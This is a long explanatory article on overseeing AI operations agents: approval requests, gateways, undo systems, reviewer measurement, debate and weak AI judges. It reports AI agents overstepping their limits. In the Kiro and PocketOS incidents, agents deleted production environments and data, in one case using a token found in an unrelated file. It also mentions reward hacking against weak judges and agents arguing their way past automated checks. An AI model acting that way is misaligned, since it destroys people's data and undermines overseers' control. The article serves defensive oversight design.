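|---|---|---|
| Exact change | Stop sending new requests to site 3 | The agent has chosen the wrong site |
| Limits set by people | No site may exceed 80% of capacity | The action breaks a standing instruction |
| Earlier steps | The agent restarted the login service at 14:02, and errors returned at 14:06 | Several harmless steps add up to a harmful one |
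| Dry-run result | Load at the other four sites rises from 60% to 75% | The remaining sites are too full |
| Blast radius | One-fifth of users move to another site, and some must log in again | The action affects more people than the fault does |
| Evidence, with links | 9% of requests fail at site 3 and 0.1% elsewhere | The diagnosis is wrong or out of date |
| Rejected alternatives | A rollback wouldn't help, because site 3 has had no release for two days | A safer action is available |
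| Way back | The command that returns traffic, which takes about five minutes | Nobody can undo the action in time |
| Missing evidence | Site 3 has sent no disk measurements since 13:50 | The agent is surer than it should be |

Google requires much of this information. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that every tool an agent uses must offer a dry run, and that agents must log the signals they used, the explanations they considered and their confidence. Google's system for adding background to alerts links each finding to its source data, so an engineer can open the graph instead of relying on the agent's description.

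Software other than the agent should show the reviewer the change, the earlier steps and the dry-run result. Otherwise any errors in the agent's account of its own actions will reach the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues take these facts from a separate recorder and tie the approval to the exact command, so any later change to the command needs another check.

A refusal also has to cover other commands that would have the same effect. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then couldn't tell whether the agent's next approach still stayed within the boundary. If an engineer refuses to drain site 3 because the other sites are too full, the refusal should also cover setting site 3's share of traffic to zero.

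A request with nine parts takes longer to read, and the volunteers who saw the most information reported a much higher workload. A team can reserve the full version for actions that could do serious harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. A request to approve a restart may only need to show the exact change, the dry run and the number of healthy copies.

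### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

Agents also write fluent reasons for what they propose. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce this overreliance when they made the answer easier to verify. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but increased their false confidence.

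An explanation helps a reviewer if it points to something that could prove it wrong. For example, the reviewer can check "Requests fail at site 3 but not elsewhere" by opening the graph. "This drain is safe because a similar one worked yesterday" sounds reassuring but gives no information about capacity today.

Automated reviewers have the same weakness. The automated check in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. In Anthropic's tests, the check missed more actions that users hadn't authorised when it also read the agent's messages and the output of its tools. A human reviewer needs some of that output, such as error rates, but the approval request can hold back the agent's argument until the reviewer has seen the evidence and recorded a first judgement.

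A team can test whether its agent's explanations help by adding them to a random half of the requests and comparing how many harmful and harmless proposals reviewers approve. If reviewers with explanations approve more of both, the explanations are probably persuading them.

### Measuring reviewers

Time per decision is the easiest measure to collect, and a team that monitors its approval queue will already have it. The team can time a few careful reviews of each kind of request and look for approvals that took much less time. A long decision time is only weak evidence of a careful review, because the engineer may have been answering a page in another window.

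The later outcomes of actions are the most important evidence of whether approvals catch mistakes, but they accumulate slowly. To test whether review has reduced the share of harmful actions from 1% to 0.5%, a team would need about 4,700 actions in each group, according to the formula for canary tests, and would have to be willing to let one group run without review. Outcomes also show little about rejected actions, because those actions never ran.

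Comparing existing groups is quicker but less reliable. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But these figures rely on a language model's grading of harm. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work in each group.

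A team can use a second review to estimate how many harmful proposals both reviewers missed. Suppose two engineers judge the same 500 proposals without seeing each other's decisions. The first finds 12 harmful proposals and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The first engineer caught 6 of the 10 that the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 60% and a total of 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 harmful proposals. Together they found 16, so about 4 got past both. This assumes that the engineers make mistakes independently. If the agent's explanation misled both in the same way, they missed more than the estimate suggests.

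A team can measure the catch rate directly by planting proposals it knows are harmful, such as a drain that would overload the other sites, and recording whether reviewers reject them. The software must discard these actions even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 27% to 73%. If they catch 50 of 100, it narrows to 40% to 60%. Planting harmless proposals as well shows whether reviewers are just rejecting more proposals of every kind.

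The same method can test other routine confirmations. When an on-call engineer at Google declares an incident over, software suggests a record of what ended it, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Papapanagiotou and colleagues use these records as correct answers when they evaluate Google's agents, so an engineer who accepts a wrong suggestion out of habit would introduce an error into those answers. A few deliberately wrong suggestions would show how often engineers do this.

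Planted faults have several drawbacks. Reviewing 20 of them at six minutes each takes two hours. They can distract an engineer during an outage, so the software should stop planting them when an incident begins, but then the team can't measure how well engineers catch mistakes when mistakes matter most. They may also be easier to spot than real faults, because a proposal that someone has made bad on purpose is rarely as convincing as one that an agent bases on a wrong diagnosis. Past proposals that engineers approved and later regretted make better test cases.

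Planting faults may also distort the measurement by making reviewers more alert than usual, because it raises the share of harmful proposals. Adding 10 faults to 1,000 proposals that already contain 10 nearly doubles that share. Some airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners attentive. A team that only wants a measurement could plant one fault in every 200 proposals to limit this effect, but at 10 proposals an hour it would need 50 eight-hour shifts to collect 20 results.

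Engineers may also resent being deceived by their own tools. A team should tell them that it plants faults, but not when, and should show them each fault right after they decide on it. It should not use the results to rank individuals, because twenty faults are too few to compare two people fairly. Ranking also gives an engineer who fears a bad score a reason to reject every doubtful proposal, even a drain that would end an outage.

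## Setting limits that no agent can override

Any reviewer will miss some harmful actions, so a team also needs limits that hold when nobody is paying attention. An action gateway, the software that every automated change must pass through, can enforce these limits. It blocks any change that breaks a fixed rule, even if the agent's justification is convincing and an engineer has approved the change.

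A gateway works outside the model, so it can stop a command that the model should never have generated. A rule in a prompt can't do this, because it influences the commands the model generates but doesn't guarantee that they comply.

### One drain through a gateway

Google calls its gateway Actus. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also call it the "Actuation Agent", but they describe its safety limits as deterministic, meaning the same request under the same conditions gets the same answer. The steps below mostly follow their account, with invented numbers. An operations agent tries to drain site 3, one of five, because 9% of requests there are failing.

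1. The agent signs in under its own identity, so the gateway can apply stricter rules to agents than to engineers.
2. The agent receives permission to request a drain of site 3 for the next ten minutes. It has no standing access that a later mistake could use.
3. The gateway confirms that the request concerns an open incident.
4. It turns the request into exact commands and does a dry run, which reports what they would change without changing it. Site 3's share of traffic would fall from 20% to zero, and no other setting would change.
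5. It calculates that load at the other four sites would rise from 60% to 75%, below the limit of 80%.
6. It checks whether anyone else is draining a site. If not, it reserves the spare capacity, so that a second request can't count on the same room.
7. It confirms that no other drain has started in the past ten minutes.
8. The gateway itself carries out the drain.
9. It keeps checking whether errors have fallen and whether the other sites are healthy.
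10. If the other sites start to fail, it returns traffic to site 3 and calls an engineer.

Only the gateway should hold the credentials that can change the load balancer. An agent with its own copy could skip every check.

Requiring drains to be linked to an open incident stops drains without a reason, but an agent that can open incidents can supply its own reason. A team can prevent this by requiring an alert from the monitoring system, but that would also block a sensible drain before any alert, for example when engineers know that a site is about to lose power.

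Dry runs catch only some problems. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain in *STRATUS* that in a Kubernetes dry run, the server processes the command and returns the result without saving it. This exposes an invalid command or an unexpected change to a setting. But the server would accept a command that specifies a nonexistent version of a program, because nothing tries to fetch that version until the change is made. A dry run also doesn't predict whether the remaining machines can carry the traffic, so the gateway calculates capacity separately.

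A rate limit determines how much damage an agent can do before anyone responds. Suppose an agent mistakenly restarts healthy copies of a program, one every second. An on-call engineer may take five minutes to acknowledge a page, and by then the agent will have restarted 300 copies. With a limit of two restarts a minute, it will have restarted 10. The limit should cover all agents together, as Google's does for drains. Otherwise 30 agents, each allowed two restarts a minute, could restart 300 copies in five minutes.

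Actus also lowers an L3 request to L2 when risk rises, so that an SRE must approve it. This suits risks that a person may understand better than the software, such as a release that is behaving oddly. But the gateway should refuse a drain that would overload the other sites, because sending the request to a tired engineer gives a harmful action another chance to go ahead. Google applies its capacity and rate checks to people as well as agents.

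### Undoing a failed repair

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Actus checks whether a mitigation worked, but they mention rollback only as something an L4 agent can do. STRATUS, a research system from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, is designed around undoing failed repairs. Its language-model agents detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair. A separate undo agent mechanically reverses any repair that makes things worse.

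To decide what counts as worse, STRATUS gives the state of the system a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × violated service targets + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers that engineers choose, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each attempted repair is a transaction, a group of commands that either all take effect or all get reversed. The repair agent records the current state and runs up to 20 commands. If the system hasn't crashed and its severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with these examples:

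| Repair | Severity before | During | After the last command | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain a machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Changes stay |
| Upgrade a program | 15 | 22 | 11 | Changes stay |
| Install a faulty version | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undo returns severity to 15 |

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional non-regression. Between transactions, severity never exceeds its level when STRATUS first detected the fault. The proof is by induction. Reading data doesn't change the system, a successful transaction ends with severity no higher than when it began, and a failed one returns the system to its starting state, so no step leaves severity above the original level.

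The proof needs three assumptions:

- **One writer at a time.** A lock prevents two agents from changing the system at once.
- **Faithful undo.** The undo agent restores the recorded state exactly, even after a crash.
- **A bounded risk window.** No transaction contains more than a set number of commands.

STRATUS enforces the second assumption by refusing any action that has no undo. It turns some destructive actions into reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent asks to delete it. It saves each object's state on a stack before changing it, and undoes changes by restoring the objects in reverse order. It also rejects chained commands and interactive sessions, because software can check one simple command far more easily than a small program. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about a tenth of the agent's commands would otherwise have made it hang.

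The guarantee covers only the states that other agents see between transactions, but users also experience the states during a transaction. In the example of the faulty version, severity doubles to 30 before the undo, and the proof doesn't rule out a rise to 300. The limit of 20 commands doesn't cap severity or duration either. Chen and colleagues chose it because success rates levelled off after about 15 steps.

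A team could add a severity ceiling that stops a transaction partway through. A ceiling of 23 would let the drain and the upgrade finish but stop the faulty version when severity reached 24. In practice, a ceiling won't separate good repairs from bad ones as reliably, because good repairs often make things worse for a while too.

The score can also miss harm. Deleting an old backup may not trigger an alert, so severity stays the same and the deletion counts as a success. A reduction in one kind of harm can also offset an increase in another. If an alert counts 1 and a missed target counts 2, a repair that clears five alerts but causes two more services to miss their targets lowers severity by one.

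### What the benchmarks show

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of problems that create faults in small cloud applications. With GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, while the best comparison agent fixed 6. On ITBench, STRATUS fixed 9 of 18 problems (50%), while the comparison agent had a success rate of 9%.

They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS fixed only two problems when it couldn't retry, and three when it could retry but not undo its earlier attempts. Undo seems to matter there because a second repair has little chance of working on a system that the first has damaged. But on ITBench, STRATUS fixed nine problems with or without undo. Restarting the affected programs cleared the alerts in eight of the 18 problems, because a restart removed the artificial faults, though it wouldn't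 remove a real configuration error.

The scores count solved problems, so they don't show how often STRATUS restored a damaged system exactly. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) treats the guarantee as a form of rollback and finds that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

Retrying also takes time. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab repair, while the best comparison agent averaged under four. STRATUS retried at least five times in more than 30% of problems. During a real outage, users would still be affected during every failed attempt.

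### Actions that nobody can undo

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when an action involves an application's own data or systems outside the cloud. Several ordinary operations break the assumption:

| Action | What an undo can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | The data, if a separate copy exists | Anything newer than that copy |
| Restarting a program | A running copy | Information that was only in memory |
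| Sending a message or payment | A correction or refund may be possible | The time before the recipient acted on it |
| Releasing a faulty version | The earlier version | Requests that failed in the meantime |

A team can at least limit the harm from failed requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and a bad repair makes 30% of them fail for four minutes. Those 72,000 failures would use about 2.8% of the monthly error budget at a 99.9% target, and nine such attempts would use a quarter of it. A gateway could stop an agent's attempts once they have used, say, 5% of the budget, and hand the incident to an engineer.

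The assumption of a single writer also fails in most production systems. STRATUS's lock controls only its own agents, so deployers, autoscalers and engineers can still change the same programs. If a deployer installs a security patch during a transaction, restoring the earlier state could remove the patch. Rising traffic could also increase severity during a good repair, and STRATUS would then undo a change that was helping. A production gateway would have to make every writer use the same lock or check for other changes before an undo. A shared lock would slow urgent work by unrelated teams, so separate locks for each service are more practical where the services don't affect one another.

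### Separating reading from writing

An agent usually needs to read much more than it needs to change. Zhao and colleagues explain why operators should separate permission to read from permission to make changes, even within one system. A service mesh, the layer of helper programs that carries traffic between services, can both show an agent how requests travel and let it reroute them.

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an operations agent into four components. An Observer plans the investigation but can't run commands. A Probe can run only read-only commands, such as those that fetch logs. An Executor can change the system, but only with commands that match one of 47 approved patterns. A fourth component shortens the results for the Observer.

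The list of approved patterns is safer than a list of forbidden commands, because the Executor can't run a destructive command that nobody thought to forbid. But an approved command can still do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong program or sets the wrong number of copies. The list also doesn't control timing, because the Observer, a language model, decides when there is enough evidence to act.

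Using the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI fixed seven of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems and STRATUS fixed three. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the separation, and say that premature repairs in STRATUS had corrupted the system's state. STRATUS's rules should have reversed any repair that made things measurably worse, so if that happened, either its undo didn't fully restore the earlier state or its severity score didn't reflect the damage.

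STRATUS also restricts its detection and diagnosis agents to reading, and the two systems differ in memory and planning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating permissions. With another small model, Qwen3-14B, AOI's average advantage over five runs was only one problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, fixed ten of the 13 with the benchmark's ordinary agent, which had neither design. Better models may therefore improve success rates more than either design does, but a high success rate doesn't limit the damage from a failure.

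Read access needs limits as well, because an agent that can read files may find a credential in one of them.

### Amazon's Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, customers in one part of mainland China couldn't use Cost Explorer, the AWS tool for tracking cloud spending. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised in February 2026. The newspaper said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

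The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people familiar with the incident, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. AWS had written an internal report but never published it. The Stack quotes the newspaper's most specific source, a senior Amazon employee who said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The employee described two outages linked to AI tools as "small but entirely foreseeable".

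Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon stressed that the event affected one service in one region and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim of a second event at AWS entirely false. According to The Decoder, however, Amazon denied only that the second incident had affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

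The two accounts of the December event are compatible. The role allowed the deletion, and Kiro, by the newspaper's account, chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same, but an excessive permission causes no harm until a person or an agent uses it. An agent searching for a way to fix a small problem might consider deleting the service's environment, an option that may never occur to an engineer who knows the service.

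CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. That safeguard evidently didn't prevent the interruption. If the newspaper's account is right, applying the principle of least privilege would have. Under this principle, a person or program has only the permissions its task requires, so Kiro's role would not have allowed it to delete the environment, whatever its diagnosis of the problem.

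Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. Reviewing a list of permissions in advance is easier than judging a command during an incident, but a reviewer can still overlook one permission in a long list. A rule that no agent's role may include permission to delete a production environment wouldn't depend on a reviewer noticing that permission.

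### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company lost its production database on April 24, 2026, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

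The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to Railway's whole programming interface. The agent used it to delete a volume of production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups in that volume, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old backup.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

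Crane writes that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When he asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The model generated this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of the cause. But the deletion strongly suggests that the instructions didn't limit what the agent could do.

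Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo this, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway later recovered the data, and Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that by April 30 Crane also said it was back. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including deletions of backups.

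Crane says that Railway didn't let customers restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that customers could limit a token to a single project or environment, but that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits don't restrict a token to one kind of operation, so a token for production domains might still have been able to delete the production database.

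The table compares what several limits would probably have done in the two incidents, if the agent had no way around them.

| Limit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the task only | Stops the deletion, if the role can't delete environments | Stops the deletion, if the token can only change domains |
| Delayed deletion | May shorten the interruption | Keeps the data recoverable |
| Link to an open production incident | May not help, because engineers had given Kiro an issue to resolve | Stops the deletion, because the task was in a test environment |
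| Dry run | Helps only if a rule or person acts on the result | Helps only if a rule or person acts on the result |
| Rate limit | Doesn't help, because one deletion is enough | Doesn't help, because one deletion is enough |

For PocketOS, delayed deletion is the most dependable of these limits, because it works even if the agent finds a powerful token and misunderstands its task. A 48-hour delay costs little more than the extra storage, but it may be too short for data that people rarely use. If an agent deletes a database on Friday afternoon and nobody needs it until Monday, the data will already be gone. Backups also need to be stored where the same credential can't reach them.

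Railway had built safeguards into its website, but the agent bypassed them through the older interface. A company that installs a gateway therefore has to find and close the other routes to production, including old interfaces, tokens stored in files, and scripts that run under an engineer's login.

### Harm that passes every check

A gateway that judges each action separately can allow a harmful series of them. Suppose an agent looking for savings removes 5% of a service's remaining machines each night for ten nights. The service is healthy after each cut, so the gateway allows each one, but only about 60% of the original capacity remains. The next time a site fails, the others can't carry its load. STRATUS's rule wouldn't prevent this either, because losing spare capacity doesn't raise severity until something else breaks.

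Listing the harmful sequences in advance isn't practical. Even AOI's 47 patterns allow about 229 million sequences of five commands, before counting the programs and numbers each command can include. A more workable rule describes a condition that must always hold, such as "the service can lose any one site" or "a recent backup exists that no agent can delete". The gateway checks the state an action would produce, regardless of the steps that led to it. Such rules still cover only the dangers that engineers have thought of.

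The gateway can also fail, often for the same reason as the service it protects. It needs current measurements to calculate capacity, a working login system to identify the agent and a network to carry out the change. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers had to repair some of their own tools before they could restore the database's address records. When a gateway loses its data, refusing every action stops automated repairs, while allowing every action removes the limits when production is least predictable. A compromise is to refuse everything except a few reversible actions that each site can take within fixed local limits, such as adding copies up to a maximum.

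An error in the gateway's own rules can affect every service that uses it. If someone mistypes the capacity limit as 8% instead of 80%, the gateway will block every drain in the company. Engineers should release new rules to a canary first, and test them with both requests the gateway should accept and requests it should refuse.

Even a correct rule can block an urgent repair. Suppose site 3 is corrupting customers' data, and draining it would raise the other sites to 85% of capacity. The 80% limit protects them from a possible overload, but waiting will certainly corrupt more data. An engineer may reasonably decide to exceed the limit, so people need an override that agents can't use. It should apply to one action, expire within minutes and record who used it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to have separate identities partly so that systems can reserve some actions for people.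 An agent working under an engineer's login would inherit the override.

Frequent overrides suggest that a limit is too strict or that engineers have stopped taking it seriously. The cost of wrong refusals is also worth measuring. In the earlier cost example, a capacity check that wrongly refused one safe drain in a hundred, causing a ten-minute delay each time, would cost about $200 per drain, far less than the $2,100 it saved. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often Actus blocks a good repair, so outsiders can't make this comparison for Google.

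## Using software and other AI models as reviewers

A gateway can block a drain that would overload the other sites, but it can't determine whether the agent has found the right fault. If agents take 2,000 actions a week and an engineer needs six minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would take 200 hours a week, enough to occupy five full-time engineers. Doubling the number of agents would double that work. Software and other AI models can check every action at a much lower cost, though some of these checks deserve more trust than others.

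### From fixed tests to model graders

The table lists the main kinds of check, starting with the most trustworthy.

| Check | Example | Main strength | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test or policy rule | No site may exceed 80% of capacity | Engineers can predict its answer | Nobody wrote a rule for this danger |
| Comparison with measured outcomes | Errors at site 3 fell from 9% to 0.1% after the repair | It doesn't depend on the agent's own account | The harm comes later, or nobody measures it |
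| A model that criticises a plan | "Site 4 has lost machines since noon and can't take this traffic" | Someone can check the objection before acting on it | The model misses a fault or invents one |
| A model that grades finished work | "Quality of investigation: 8 out of 10" | It can assess work that no rule describes | The grade contains nothing to check |

The order depends on how easily someone can find out that a check was wrong. An engineer can read a rule or repeat a measurement. A critic's objection usually names a fact that software or a person can look up, such as the number of machines at site 4. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts and similarly concluded that they may be useful for writing comments under human oversight but aren't suitable for scoring or screening.

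*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check code against itself. Suppose an agent writes a script that removes idle machines. The reviewer can confirm that the script does this correctly, but it can't tell that engineers wanted to keep some idle machines in case a site failed. If the engineers write that requirement down, a fixed test can enforce it on every later change. A team can also turn a reviewer's objection into a rule once the same objection has proved right several times.

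### What production shows, and how soon

Operations has an advantage over many other fields where people want AI models to review AI work, because a repair that restores service usually lowers the error rate within minutes, whatever the agent or its reviewer predicted. AI Operator relies on this when it waits after each mitigation.

An alert can also clear by itself, so an agent's success rate has to be compared with how often alerts clear without action. If 40% of alerts clear within ten minutes with no action, an agent whose alerts clear 70% of the time in the same window has fixed only about half of the problems that needed fixing. When many copies of a program are failing, the agent can restart half of them first and compare the two groups, much as a deployer compares a canary with the old version. This doesn't work for a change that affects every copy at once, such as an edit to a shared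 database.

Some harm doesn't show up in a check ten minutes after the action:

| What the early check misses | Example | A later check |
|---|---|---|
| A repair that removes only the symptom | A restart empties leaking memory, which fills up again in eight hours | Count repeats of the alert over the next week |
| Lost spare capacity | An agent removes idle machines, and the service stays healthy until a site fails | Calculate each night whether the service could lose a site |
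| Slow harm | A new setting stops the backups, and nobody needs one for a month | Alert an engineer when the latest backup is too old |

A score based only on cleared alerts can favour the worse repair. An agent that restarts a leaking program every eight hours records 21 successes in a week, while one that fixes the leak by rolling back the faulty release records only one. The team should therefore treat repeats of the same alert as one unresolved incident.

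### Checking how the agent reached its decision

An outcome check examines the result of an action, while a process check examines the investigation that led to it. If an agent restarts a program without looking at any evidence and the alert happens to clear, the agent passes the outcome check. A process check can still detect the faulty method before the agent fails on a harder incident.

A process check requires a good record of the agent's work. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the record separate observed facts, each with its source and time, from inferences, each with a stated uncertainty. It should also include the tests the agent proposed to distinguish between competing explanations. Software can check the facts by fetching the same measurements again, but a person or another model must judge whether the agent should have examined a recent release before restarting the program.

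Some evidence for process checks comes from mathematics. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step of a solution produced much better results than feedback on the final answer alone. But a step in a proof is usually right or wrong, whereas two engineers can investigate the same outage in different but equally sensible ways. A grader that compares an agent's steps with one engineer's record could penalise a good investigation because its steps were different.

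Google uses both kinds of check in its nightly tests. A model grades the investigation, and fixed code scores the final mitigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the fixed code accepts a rollback only if the agent names the exact program and version. A vague but sensible-sounding answer therefore fails.

### Critique and debate

Asking a second model to criticise a plan is the simplest scalable oversight method that applies here. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, goes further by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who may know less than either of them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out.

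*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In one version, which researchers call consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution alone. In the other, a critic as strong as the proposer also agreed or disagreed with the solution.

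The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions while rejecting about as many correct ones as before.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution less often after a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two explanations from general differences in capability. Before relying on a critic, a team can test for both problems by giving the critic and the judge past repair plans with known results, comparing their accuracy, and reading the records to see whether the judge looked anything up.

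People can benefit from debate too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. In one, people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

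Many participants began with a false belief about the topic, which explains why their initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Debate corrected some of those beliefs but left people only slightly more accurate than guessing. Engineers may do better because they know more about their own services and can check claims against live measurements. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

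A full debate is probably too slow for an outage. In Carro and colleagues' format, each side makes three arguments of up to 100 words. At 240 words a minute, an engineer would need up to two and a half minutes to read all six. In the earlier example of a drain during an outage that costs $2,000 a minute, that reading would cost up to $5,000, about twice what approval saved on average. Reading one 100-word critique would cost about $830. Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so engineers may lose little by reading only one critique.

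A critic can also select which actions an engineer reviews. Suppose 2% of the 2,000 weekly actions are bad, and a critic flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It flags 130 actions, 32 of them bad. Reviewing only those takes 13 hours instead of 200, but the engineer doesn't see the other eight bad actions.

### When the judge is weaker than the agent

A reviewer that runs on every action costs money, so a team may be tempted to use a smaller model than the one that runs the agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as this gap in capability grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each model an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. The overseer's chance of winning is

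*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*opponent's score* − *overseer's score*) ÷ 400))

An overseer 400 Elo points behind its opponent wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate scores as overseer and as opponent in each game, and compared these with its general Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers.

In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were its opponents. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters scored about the same as weaker ones. Encouragingly, this suggests that a capable judge can cope with very persuasive debaters. But the debaters' result is partly due to the debate format, in which an equally strong opponent answers each misleading argument. The format would not protect the judge if the two debaters cooperated to deceive it.

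Engels and colleagues then estimated how well oversight would work if the final opponent were 400 points above the first overseer in general capability. They allowed for intermediate models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one, whenever that improved the odds. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game, hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games, where guessing almost never wins. The experiments used simple games and models from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages aren't forecasts for a cloud service.

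A weak judge also makes predictable mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrate more accurate models because they reject correct answers that differ from their own. A small model reviewing a stronger operations agent might therefore object to a good repair that it doesn't understand.

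The mistakes matter more if a company trains its agent on the judge's grades, because the agent can learn to exploit those mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on a weaker judge's grades for mathematics problems soon learned to get good grades for wrong answers. When a critic took part in training, the judge remained accurate. The paper warns that, without limits on the model and the critic, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

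Google already uses a judge model to improve the AI Operator agent. After one failed mitigation, the judge wrote a critique of the agent's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for a fix. The judge compares the agent's actions with responses that human experts have verified, which gives engineers a way to notice a bad grade. They would lack that check if the judge graded without those responses.

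### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one misses. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of bad actions and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both miss

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad actions. If their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), both miss the same bad action only 4% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, this rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. With 40 bad actions a week, about five would get past both reviewers, compared with one or two if their errors were independent.

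Researchers have measured this correlation for language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models about the logical relationship between sentences that 100 people had already labelled. Both used the same formula to convert the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

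independent judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

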